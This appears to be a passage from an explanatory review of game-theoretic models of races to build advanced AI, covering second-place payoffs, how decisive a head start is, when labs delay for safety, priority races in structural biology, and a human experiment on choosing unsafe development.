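Both models take the number of racers as given. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020) treats the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. It finds that a winner-takes-all prize leaves only the most competitive teams in the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes that Naudé and Dimitri do not discuss safety, but their result matters for delay because the number of rivals affects a delaying team's risk of being overtaken.

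A simple contest shows why weaker teams stay out. Suppose a team's chance of winning equals its share of all the research done, and two strong teams can each do a unit of research at a cost of 1. For a prize of 100, each does 25 units. A third team's first unit would give it about a 2 percent chance of winning, which is worth 2. If a unit costs this team more than 2, it stays out. Making the prize ten times larger would not change its decision, because the strong teams would do ten times as much research.

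Now suppose every loser receives 60, including a team that did no research. The teams are then competing only for the gap of 40 between winning and losing, so the strong teams each buy 10 units instead of 25, and the weak team still stays out. But if only teams that take part can receive the second prize, it may draw weaker teams in, as it did in Hill and Stein's model of scientific competition.

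A winner-take-all prize can push the cost of delay, λ(1 − β) + r, in either direction. It raises the cost by reducing β to zero, but it may also lower λ by leaving fewer rivals. Delay is as costly against two rivals in a winner-take-all race as it is against four equally fast rivals when every later finisher receives half the first prize.

Fewer rivals may also make the racers more careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. They find that splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed.

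### The argument that any delay is ruinous

Opponents of delay often argue that AI is winner-take-all and a rival is close behind, so a developer that stops to make its system safer will lose everything to one that does not. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) attributes versions of the claim that a rival will press ahead to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen.

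The argument relies on four premises:

1. The runner-up gets nothing.
2. A short delay is enough to lose the lead.
3. The rival will press ahead whatever the developer does.
4. Coming second is at least as bad as the catastrophe that the delay might prevent.

**The runner-up gets nothing.** Armstrong and colleagues test how much this premise matters by varying e, and Han and colleagues do so by varying the size of b relative to the prize. Other models drop the premise. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the second country a positive payoff because it can adopt the technology once the first has developed it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no finishing line, and both companies earn profits throughout. The follower's profit shrinks relative to the leader's as the capability gap grows, but it never reaches zero.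 If one gap leaves the follower with half the leader's profit, a gap twice as large leaves it with a quarter.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the prize can make labs rush. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the baseline and 4 percent if the three labs all follow the pace that is best for them jointly. Removing the contest for the prize before any other incentive closes more than 90 percent of this gap. Gan also removes the incentives in the opposite order, and the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap when averaged over both orders.

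Each of these models assumes a payoff for the runner-up and works out what follows, so none can show whether a real runner-up would get nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the winner-take-all premise in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that the winner of a race to AGI would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a strong version of the premise that a short delay loses the lead, since the team with the highest score always wins in their model. Even so, the leader in their winner-take-all race is in danger only if it delays for longer than its lead. The premise is much more plausible for a developer with no lead, because it has no margin for delay.

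Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a model to explain why companies might keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would affect companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." But the model also implies that if one company can credibly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too.

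A pause can also be worthwhile when the rival does not slow down. In one equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader stops once its technology is far enough ahead of what is known to be safe, while the follower keeps racing and catches up. The leader accepts this because it keeps earning profits during the pause and would lose them in a disaster. This pacing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is high and unrestrained racing is not, but racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, either can happen, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

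For states, whether a pause is worthwhile can depend heavily on what the rival does. In the earlier example from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, pausing while the rival races on is worthwhile in a winner-take-all race only if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival pauses too, the threshold falls to 1.6.

When Armstrong and colleagues set e to 1, they assume that coming second is as bad as a catastrophe. But even a company that loses every customer to a rival is better off than it would be after a disaster.

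*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assigns separate payoffs to winning, losing and doom in a race between two sides. If neither side is building, starting alone has a lower expected payoff than not building when the probability of doom is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. The payoff for losing does not affect the threshold, because a side that builds alone cannot lose the race.

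The gap between the winner's and loser's prizes matters once the other side is building. In the post's model, each side has an even chance of winning if both build, and the probability of doom is the same whoever wins. Joining the race therefore adds no danger, and if the outcome is safe, it gains a side half the prize gap on average. Even a small gap makes joining worthwhile. This is the strongest support any of these models gives for racing, but it depends on the assumption that a second developer adds no risk.

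That assumption fails if racing makes both sides less careful, or if the loser's AI can also do damage. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rival states have more reason to race, but also more reason to start a war to stop the leader. The belief that the winner takes everything therefore also raises the estimated danger of racing.

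Even if the runner-up gets nothing, a developer loses little by delaying when its rival is far behind. If the rival has a 1 percent chance of finishing each month, waiting six months reduces the developer's expected prize by about 6 percent, or a little more with discounting. The delay is still worthwhile if the extra work raises the developer's chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 80 to 90 percent.

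## How far a head start decides who wins

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Real leads may matter much less. A lab that releases a month early may lose its customers to a better model the following year, and one that releases a month late may still become the market leader. Decisiveness is how strongly a given head start raises the chance of winning the prize. It differs from the prize gap, because a month's lead may do little to secure an enormous prize but be enough to guarantee a modest one. Losing a month greatly lowers a lab's expected payoff only if the lead matters and the prize gap is large.

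### Odds instead of a finishing line

Gan's model keeps the two apart. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps an enterprise value B, and one lab also wins a prize Π. The arrival dates determine only the odds. A lab that arrives in month T wins the prize with probability

p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the labs).

The sensitivity κ measures how decisive a head start is. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by e^κ. If κ is 0, the winner is decided by chance and speed doesn't help, while a very large κ makes the first lab to arrive almost certain to win.

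In the baseline, κ is 0.075 per month, so a month's lead multiplies a lab's odds by 1.08 and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. When three labs arrive together, each has a 33 percent chance of the prize. A lab that arrives a month before two rivals who arrive together has a 35 percent chance, and a lab with a year's lead over them has a 55 percent chance.

A lab that arrives late therefore loses less than the prizes alone suggest. In the baseline, the lab that wins the prize gets 4B and the others get B. But a lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together gets 2.65B on average, and each rival gets 1.67B, which is 63 percent as much. With a lead of one month, each rival averages 96 percent as much as the leader. From here on, β in Gan's model means B/(B + Π), the payoff from losing the prize divided by the payoff from winning it.

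The difference is greatest for short delays. If κ were infinite, a lab's expected payoff would drop from 2B to B if it fell one day behind two level rivals. At the baseline κ, a six-month delay reduces that payoff by about 14 percent, before discounting.

### The hurdle for one more month

Suppose N labs are level and one of them considers another month of delay. Its chance of the prize is 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that chance by about κ(N − 1)/N². To express the loss as a fraction of what the lab expects to earn, multiply by Π and divide by B + Π/N. The result is κ(N − 1)π/N, where

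π = Π/(Π + NB)

is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn. With discounting at a rate r, the month costs the lab

r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

This has the same form as the simple formula λ(1 − β) + r, with decisiveness replacing the rival's hazard rate λ and the prize share replacing the relative gap 1 − β.

The benefit depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, V: the amount by which another month of development, taken by every lab, would reduce the cumulative hazard of catastrophe. One lab accounts for only 1/N of the industry's danger, so its own delay achieves only V/N. It accepts the month if V/N is at least as large as the cost, which means

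V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In the baseline, where the prize share is one half, this gives the earlier hurdle of 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the other two, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If the three labs could set a common pace, they would accept any month of delay worth at least 0.25 percent, one thirty-third of the hurdle in the race, because somebody wins the prize whatever the pace.

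Adding rivals raises the hurdle even if the prizes stay the same, because each lab has more competitors to take the prize from. The hurdle is 5.0 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 and then to 81 percent.

### Changing the prize or the decisiveness

For a given number of labs, the prize share follows directly from the second-place ratio:

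π = (1 − β)/(1 + (N − 1)β).

With three labs, a β of 0.1 gives a prize share of 0.75, a β of 0.25 gives 0.5, and a β of 0.5 gives 0.25. Gan calculated the outcome for each prize share with κ at its baseline value, and also with κ halved and with κ doubled.

| Case | β | Hurdle per month | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
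| Speed does not affect the odds (κ = 0) | 0.25 | 0.75% | 0.3% | 55 months | 12% |
| κ halved | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Larger second prize | 0.5 | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Smaller second prize | 0.1 | 12.0% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| κ doubled | 0.25 | 15.8% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Raising β from 0.25 to 0.5 has the same effect as halving κ. The hurdle contains κ and π only as a product, so a large prize that speed hardly influences gives a lab no more reason to hurry than a small prize that speed influences strongly.

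The risk stops rising at 81 percent because the labs run out of computing power. Each must spend 5 percent of it on safety research, which leaves at most 95 percent for capabilities. The labs already reach that limit at a β of 0.1, so a fully winner-take-all prize would raise the hurdle from 12 to 15.8 percent without making them go any faster. In this scenario, a moderate improvement in the second prize can therefore matter a great deal, but a tiny second prize has the same effect as none.

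### What the speed of a race can reveal

In Gan's model, only the product κπ can be inferred from the speed of a race, so the pace of AI development can't show that the market is close to winner-take-all. Three labs would race at the baseline speed if β were 0.5 and a year's lead multiplied a lab's odds of winning by 6, but also if the prize were winner-take-all and a year's lead multiplied the odds by only 1.6. Telling these cases apart would require separate evidence on what the losers earn or how often early leaders lose their position.

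The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18-month race and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project, as does the 75 percent risk. Gan then assumed that the prize is half of the industry's value and that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. He chose the κ that makes this spending the best choice for each lab. The baseline κ of 0.075 therefore follows from an assumed speed and was not measured in the AI market.

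The assumed danger matters as much. Gan also ran the scenario with a 25 percent risk at full speed. The labs race at the same speed in this version, but the hurdle that explains their behavior is only 1.7 percent a month. That implies a κ of about 0.01, so a year's lead would improve a lab's odds by about 12 percent instead of multiplying them by 2.5. The contest also accounts for only 44 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common pace, down from 65 percent, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the incentives.

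If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and each lab's disregard for the danger to others are enough to make the labs go at least as fast as Gan assumed, even without the contest. Gan notes that AI researchers in surveys give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though the researchers were not asked about a full-speed race.

### How rivals respond to one lab's restraint

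When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. With three or more labs, this moves a rival's chance closer to one half, where an extra month's lead changes it most, so the rival has a reason to speed up. But the rival also expects to earn more, so it would lose more in a catastrophe relative to any given gain in its chances, which is a reason to slow down.

After a slight slowdown, the second effect is stronger if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). In terms of the second-place ratio, rivals therefore slow down too if

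β < 1/(N − 1)².

When one lab slows down slightly, a single rival always slows down too. Two rivals do so if β is below 0.25, but four do so only if β is below about 0.06. A slight slowdown is therefore most likely to spread when there are few labs and the prize is close to winner-take-all. With a larger second prize (a higher β), a lab loses less by slowing down, but its rivals may be less inclined to follow.

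Large slowdowns have a different effect. If one of three labs adopts the pace that would be best for all three jointly, it takes 69 months. In the baseline, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, but it would fall to 6 percent if all three adopted that pace. The restrained lab arrives about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1 percent chance of the prize. By Gan's payoff formula, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth while each rival's more than doubles, so nearly all the benefit of its caution goes to its competitors.

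Requiring more safety work from every lab does not remove the incentive to race. If each lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research instead of 5 percent, the labs shift their remaining computing power from serving customers to developing capabilities, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. By contrast, the contest would disappear if every lab published its capability research at once, since none could then get ahead.

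In Gan's model, each lab commits to a constant pace at the start, so it cannot react when a rival pulls ahead or stops. Labs also earn nothing from customers during the race. *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* change both assumptions.

### When both firms earn throughout the race

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that earn profits continuously. Each firm's technology advances at a steady speed until the firm stops for good. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, but the lagging firm always earns something, so second place brings a smaller stream of income rather than a single payoff at the end.

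Once its rival has stopped, a firm keeps developing only while the percentage growth rate of its profits exceeds the disaster rate. If another month of development raises all its later profits by 5 percent, the firm stops when the disaster rate reaches 5 percent a month. The discount rate does not affect the decision because it reduces the value of the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion.

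In this rule, the amount that a lagging firm earns has no direct effect. What matters is how steeply profit rises as a firm improves its relative position. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has a parameter γ that works much like Gan's κ, except that a lead in technology raises a firm's share of the market instead of its chance of a prize. A firm's profit also grows with its own technology at a rate g, even if its share stays the same. When the firms are level, a further step raises profit at the rate

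g + γ/2.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, g is 0.3 and the disaster rate starts at 0.2 per unit of time and rises as the technology advances. If γ is 0, the firms always split the market equally, and they stop when the disaster rate reaches 0.3. If γ is 1, they may continue until it reaches 0.8. The stronger link between a lead and market share extends the race from 1 unit of time to 3.5.

Neither firm goes past this point if each can see immediately when the other stops. A firm can stop there without fear of falling behind, because it knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue alone.

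When γ is higher still, at about 1.8 or more in the same example, a lead matters a great deal, yet there is an equilibrium in which one firm stops early and accepts second place. This leaves its rival with less market share still to win, so the rival stops sooner than it otherwise would. The firm that stopped early gains from the lower risk of disaster.

These results assume that the danger ends when development stops. If systems already in use remain dangerous, a firm stops when its profit growth is below the increase in the disaster rate divided by the sum of r and the current disaster rate. For example, if r is 0.1 and the disaster rate is rising by 0.1 per unit of time, a firm facing a current rate of 0.2 stops if profit growth is below 33 percent, while a firm facing a rate of 0.7 stops only if growth is below 12.5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having nothing left to lose.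 A firm that already faces severe danger has little future profit to protect, so it is more willing to add to the danger.

### Why each firm would rather stop second

Real firms may not learn immediately that a rival has stopped. Until the rival finds out, it keeps developing, which reduces the profits of the firm that stopped and can still cause a disaster. The firm that stops second also ends up with the better technology. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to stop first.

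In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, the disaster rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. If both firms stop together, each firm's future is worth 10 times its current profit per unit of time. If both race forever, it is worth 1.2 times that profit. A firm that stops alone, with a rival that never notices, has a future worth 0.7 times that profit.

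Now suppose a firm takes 0.1 units of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped, and then stops too. The first to stop gets 8.9 and the second gets 9.5. Both payoffs are far better than racing, but the difference makes each firm wait for the other to stop. The wait is short if firms notice quickly, because the advantage of stopping second is smaller when the delay is shorter. If noticing takes long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain.

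Distrust does more damage than a delay in noticing that a rival has stopped. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may never stop, and that a firm takes two units of time on average to notice a stop. With the same numbers, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm believes there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may stop together or race forever. Above 17 percent, a firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever, even if its rival will stop only after noticing.

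The thresholds are low because racing is so bad in this example. They also show why better monitoring does not always help. Better monitoring makes stopping first more attractive, since a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces the loss from continuing until the rival has visibly stopped, which can undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once.

### When the leader lets the follower catch up

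Stopping is permanent in *Racing to Ruin*. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and resume. They also add a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises steadily, and the danger depends only on how far the leader's capability exceeds it.

Whether the leader waits depends on how large the danger is relative to two cutoffs. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. Let the safety threshold rise at a fraction g of full speed. A firm that races instead of keeping to the safe pace gains an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time.

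If both firms race, their profits grow faster than at the safe pace by (1 − g)(a − b). The effective disaster rate summarizes the danger along the path of a race. When it is below (1 − g)(a − b), both firms prefer racing to safe development, and no equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the current state keeps two tied firms at the safe pace. Against a rival that races whatever happens, a firm gains (1 − g)a by racing too. When the disaster rate is above (1 − g)a, racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would do better to slow down for a while even though its rival would keep racing.

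Either outcome is possible between the two cutoffs. This range is (1 − g)b wide, so it exists only because a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits.

The choice between waiting and racing can depend on a small difference in payoff. In one worked example, the leader is at the safety threshold and slightly ahead, so the follower earns 74 percent as much as the leader. The disaster rate is 0.9, between cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If the follower will keep racing after it draws level, the leader gets 0.3396 from waiting for it and then resuming the race, and 0.3448 from racing immediately. Waiting would lower its payoff by 1.5 percent, so it races. If both firms would instead keep to the safe pace once level, the leader prefers to wait, because giving up the same lead then gains it lasting safety.

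The follower has reasons to hurry in either case. Its progress raises its profits, and a slow follower would make the leader wait longer, which makes waiting less attractive to the leader. The leader keeps racing if its technology is already far above the threshold, because a pause long enough for safety research to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

Companies may also have more advanced models internally than they have released. If rivals see only released models, a firm can speed up in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. In the range where cooperation depends on the threat of a renewed race, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms cannot sustain the safe pace if the delay between development and release is long enough. This result assumes that the disaster rate never rises above the upper cutoff. They suggest that outside evaluators who track internal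 models could help rivals notice a speed-up sooner.

### Why decisive races are usually more dangerous

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies a race between two states. It adapts Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model so that the state with the higher score no longer wins for certain. A lead of k multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(mk), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73 percent chance of winning if m is 5 and a 98 percent chance if m is 20. The original model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

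A state has little reason to accept the danger of cutting safety when m is low, because the cut hardly changes its chance of winning, but when m is high, even a small cut may decide the race.

The effect is easiest to calculate when neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In one of the paper's illustrations, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, which makes β 0.1. The formula gives no risk of disaster until m reaches about 4.8. The risk then rises to 11 percent at an m of 10 and 16 percent at 20, and approaches 20 percent as m keeps growing. So a race can be close to winner-take-all and still be safe if a small lead only slightly raises the chance of winning.

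Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know nothing about capabilities or know only their own, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. If each state also knows its rival's capability, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely indecisive one. In their simulations of this case, risk climbs steeply until m, the measure of decisiveness, is about 20 and then falls slightly. It probably falls because the weaker state cuts safety more than the stronger one. As decisiveness rises, the stronger, more careful state wins more often, which offsets some of the harm from lower safety on both sides.

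Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less intensely, or that they are almost level and both cut safety. In the paper's illustration, openness makes the race safer if decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above 6. This qualifies Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that knowing more can make a race riskier.

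A larger prize gap raises the risk more when decisiveness is high. In a highly decisive race between states that know each other's capabilities, the simulated risk can approach its maximum even when enmity is low. The product κπ in Gan's model has a similar effect, in that a better second prize reduces the risk most where small leads settle the race.

Nobody has measured m for AI or any other technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is low when success requires searching through many possible ideas, and high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. By that reasoning, a head start does more to decide who wins in a race to scale up a known method than in a race to find a new one.

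They illustrate the difference with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it could finish a bomb. Spending then rose steeply, and the first test went ahead although some project physicists still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have increased the urgency anyway.

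If AI development follows the same course, a developer would lose the least from a month's delay early on, when nobody knows which approach will work. In Gan's scenario, however, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of a full-speed race. Early safety research still helps, but a developer that waits to see the danger before slowing down would have to do so when a lead matters most.

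## Coming second in scientific races and in laboratory experiments

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured a second-place payoff instead of assuming one. They compared the first and second teams of structural biologists to publish the three-dimensional shape of the same protein. Because each protein has one right answer, two teams that solve it produce nearly the same result, so a difference in reward probably comes from the order in which they published.

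### How two dates reveal a race

Journals require structural biologists to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive records the date of the upload, called the deposit date, and the release date, usually two to six months later, when the public can see the structure. Until then the structure stays secret, even from the journal's reviewers. If two teams deposit the same protein before either structure is released, neither can have seen the other's result before finishing its own. The team with the earlier release date wins. The archive releases every structure after a year even if the team never publishes, so the data include teams that lost and gave up on publishing.

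Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. In one, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a rival team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team still deposited its structure a week before the Leiden team, and its structure came out two months earlier. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

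Winners and losers can be compared fairly well because better teams win only slightly more often. About 28 percent of winners and 22 percent of losers came from a top-50 university. From the teams' records alone, Hill and Stein would have expected winners to receive about 6 percent more citations. The two groups' structures were almost equally precise. Once both teams have deposited their structures, which one comes first depends largely on how fast journals and reviewers work, and the teams can hardly influence that. Adjusting for differences between the teams lowers the estimated citation penalty for coming second only from about 25 to 21 percent.

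### What the losing team receives

The losing paper receives 21 percent fewer citations over five years than the winning one. It therefore gets 44 percent of the pair's total citations, whereas under a winner-take-all model it would get none. Measured in citations, β is 0.79, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.70 to 0.88. Losing papers are also 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal in their field, but 85 percent of them are published.

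Journals account for most of the penalty. When both papers appear in ranked journals, the losing paper receives 16 percent fewer citations, but only 4 percent fewer after adjusting for which journal published each paper. Top journals seem to reject most papers once a rival has published. Of the losing papers that appeared in journals like *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the winner's structure came out. Editors therefore largely determine the penalty and can change it. *PLoS Biology*, for example, adopted a policy of considering papers that confirm a recently published result.

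The penalty also depends on how late the second paper is. Papers that come out within a month of each other receive about the same number of citations, while a paper eight months behind receives about half as many as the winner. Part of this difference may arise because weaker teams take longer. But if lateness itself is the main cause, a single average β overstates the loss from a short delay and understates the loss from a long one.

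Some teams learn that they have lost before they finish. Those that carry on take 1.4 years longer than teams that had already deposited. They tend to solve additional structures and write more about what the protein does, and they more often use the winner's structure to help solve their own. This is a form of catch-up value. Their citation penalty is 28 percent, only moderately larger than in the main sample, but this figure excludes teams that gave up before depositing anything, so it probably understates the average loss.

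In the five years after a race, scientists on losing teams publish about as many papers as those on winning teams, but receive 20 percent fewer citations for them. The gap is 34 percent for newcomers (scientists who first published no more than seven years before the race) and 16 percent for more experienced scientists. Losers are 6 percent less likely to still be depositing protein structures five years later. The ten-year estimates are smaller and too imprecise to show whether the effect lasts. When later work is counted, the average β remains about 0.8, but β for newcomers is nearer 0.66.

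Reputation affects a team's citations as much as finishing order does. When two teams have similar reputations, the winner gets about 55 percent of the pair's citations. A well-known team that beats a lesser-known one gets 65 percent, but a lesser-known team that beats a well-known one gets only 46 percent, less than the team it beat. The quality of the structures does not explain the difference.

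Both kinds of team still do better by winning. In these mismatched races, coming second reduces the well-known team's share of citations from 65 to 54 percent and the lesser-known team's from 46 to 35 percent, a loss of 11 points each. If the pairs' total citations are similar, β is 0.83 for the well-known team and 0.76 for the lesser-known team, which therefore has more reason to hurry.

### What scientists expect to lose

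In 2019, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine having just completed a very promising project. The 822 who responded estimated the chance that a rival would publish first and what would happen to their own paper if the rival's appeared in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with the data for all projects and for those most like the imagined one.

| | Scientists' estimate | All projects | Most similar projects |
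|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citation penalty for losing | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The scientists thus believed that β was about 0.41, when it was at least 0.79. They also greatly overestimated the risk of losing, and the two errors multiply. Their answers imply an expected loss of 16 percent of a project's citations to a rival that publishes first. The actual figure is about 0.6 percent for all projects and 1.1 percent for the most similar ones.

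Some of this pessimism may come from the survey itself. Only 9 percent of the scientists contacted took part, and those most worried about rivals may have been the most likely to answer. Respondents may also have counted rivals whose work overlapped with theirs but was on a different protein. Counting them could explain part of the difference in the risk of losing, but it explains less of why respondents expected such a large penalty.

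A racer decides how long to wait based on how large it believes the prize gap is, even if that belief is wrong. In the earlier example from Hill and Stein's model, where a competitor is certain and the window is ten months, a scientist who believes β is 0.79 expects a month's delay to reduce her expected credit by 1.2 percent. If she believes β is 0.41, she expects a reduction of 4.2 percent. Accurate information could therefore lead scientists to take more time even if the prizes stay the same, and the same would hold for AI developers if they overestimate the advantage of releasing first.

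### How competition affects quality

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein tested their model's prediction that scientists rush the most important projects because these attract the most competitors. They estimated each protein's importance from what scientists knew before anyone had solved its structure, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated importance with proteins at the 10th.

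Among about 16,000 new structures from university and company laboratories, the important ones were 60 percent more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from data collection to deposit. The important structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The quality score combines the level of detail in the X-ray data, the fit between the proposed structure and data held back for checking, and the share of physically implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks all three measures, so scientists cannot inflate them.

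Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts difficulty, reduces the quality difference by only about a tenth. This suggests that the difference does not arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. It also does not seem to arise only because careless scientists choose important projects more often, since the pattern appears even among projects led by the same scientist. In that comparison, the quality difference is about 0.5 standard deviations, although the difference in working time is no longer statistically significant.

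Structural genomics groups are publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein shape as possible, and they care less than other laboratories about being first. They publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. The quality of their structures falls less steeply as the importance of the protein rises. If structures of important proteins were worse only because those proteins are harder to work on, the decline should be about as steep for everyone.

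This comparison comes close to testing the effect of a smaller prize gap, because a team that cares little about priority loses little by coming second. It also shows that speed alone is poor evidence that a team rushed its work. The genomics groups take an average of 0.6 years from data collection to deposit, compared with 1.7 years for other laboratories, probably in part because the genomics groups often skip writing a paper.

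Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how important or competitive a project seemed. Researchers expected more competition for important projects. When they believed a project was very competitive, they worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

Other scientists eventually make up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. This usually takes a new experiment, at about $120,000 per structure, which is more than it would have cost the first team to take more time. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing had made worse, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion when allowing for more uncertainty in the cost per structure.

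All this happened in a field where the losing paper receives about four-fifths as many citations as the winner. A generous second prize is therefore not enough to prevent haste, at least when racers believe the prize is much smaller than it is.

### People in an idealised AI race

The biologists were competing for credit, and their haste endangered nobody. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a test with rules closer to those in the models of AI races. Pairs of people recruited online played rival companies in a version of the game by Han and colleagues.

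In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in the round itself:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, however small the lead, and players who were level split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved the risk. The loser received no prize but did not risk a setback.

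This race is nearly winner-take-all. Over nine rounds, a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe earns 5.4 units, while the rival earns 121.6 if it avoids a setback. That makes β about 0.04.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The results did not support the experimenters' predictions that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, or that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

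The rival's last move was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, after adjusting for the player's own last move and position in the race. This doesn't prove that one choice caused the other, since both depend on what happened earlier in the game. But it is consistent with players copying each other, in which case one developer's visible caution could make its rival more careful.

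The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant without adjusting for the player's first move (p = 0.113). In simpler regressions, players who were ahead appear to take more risks. The experimenters looked for the effect only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

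### Language models in the same race

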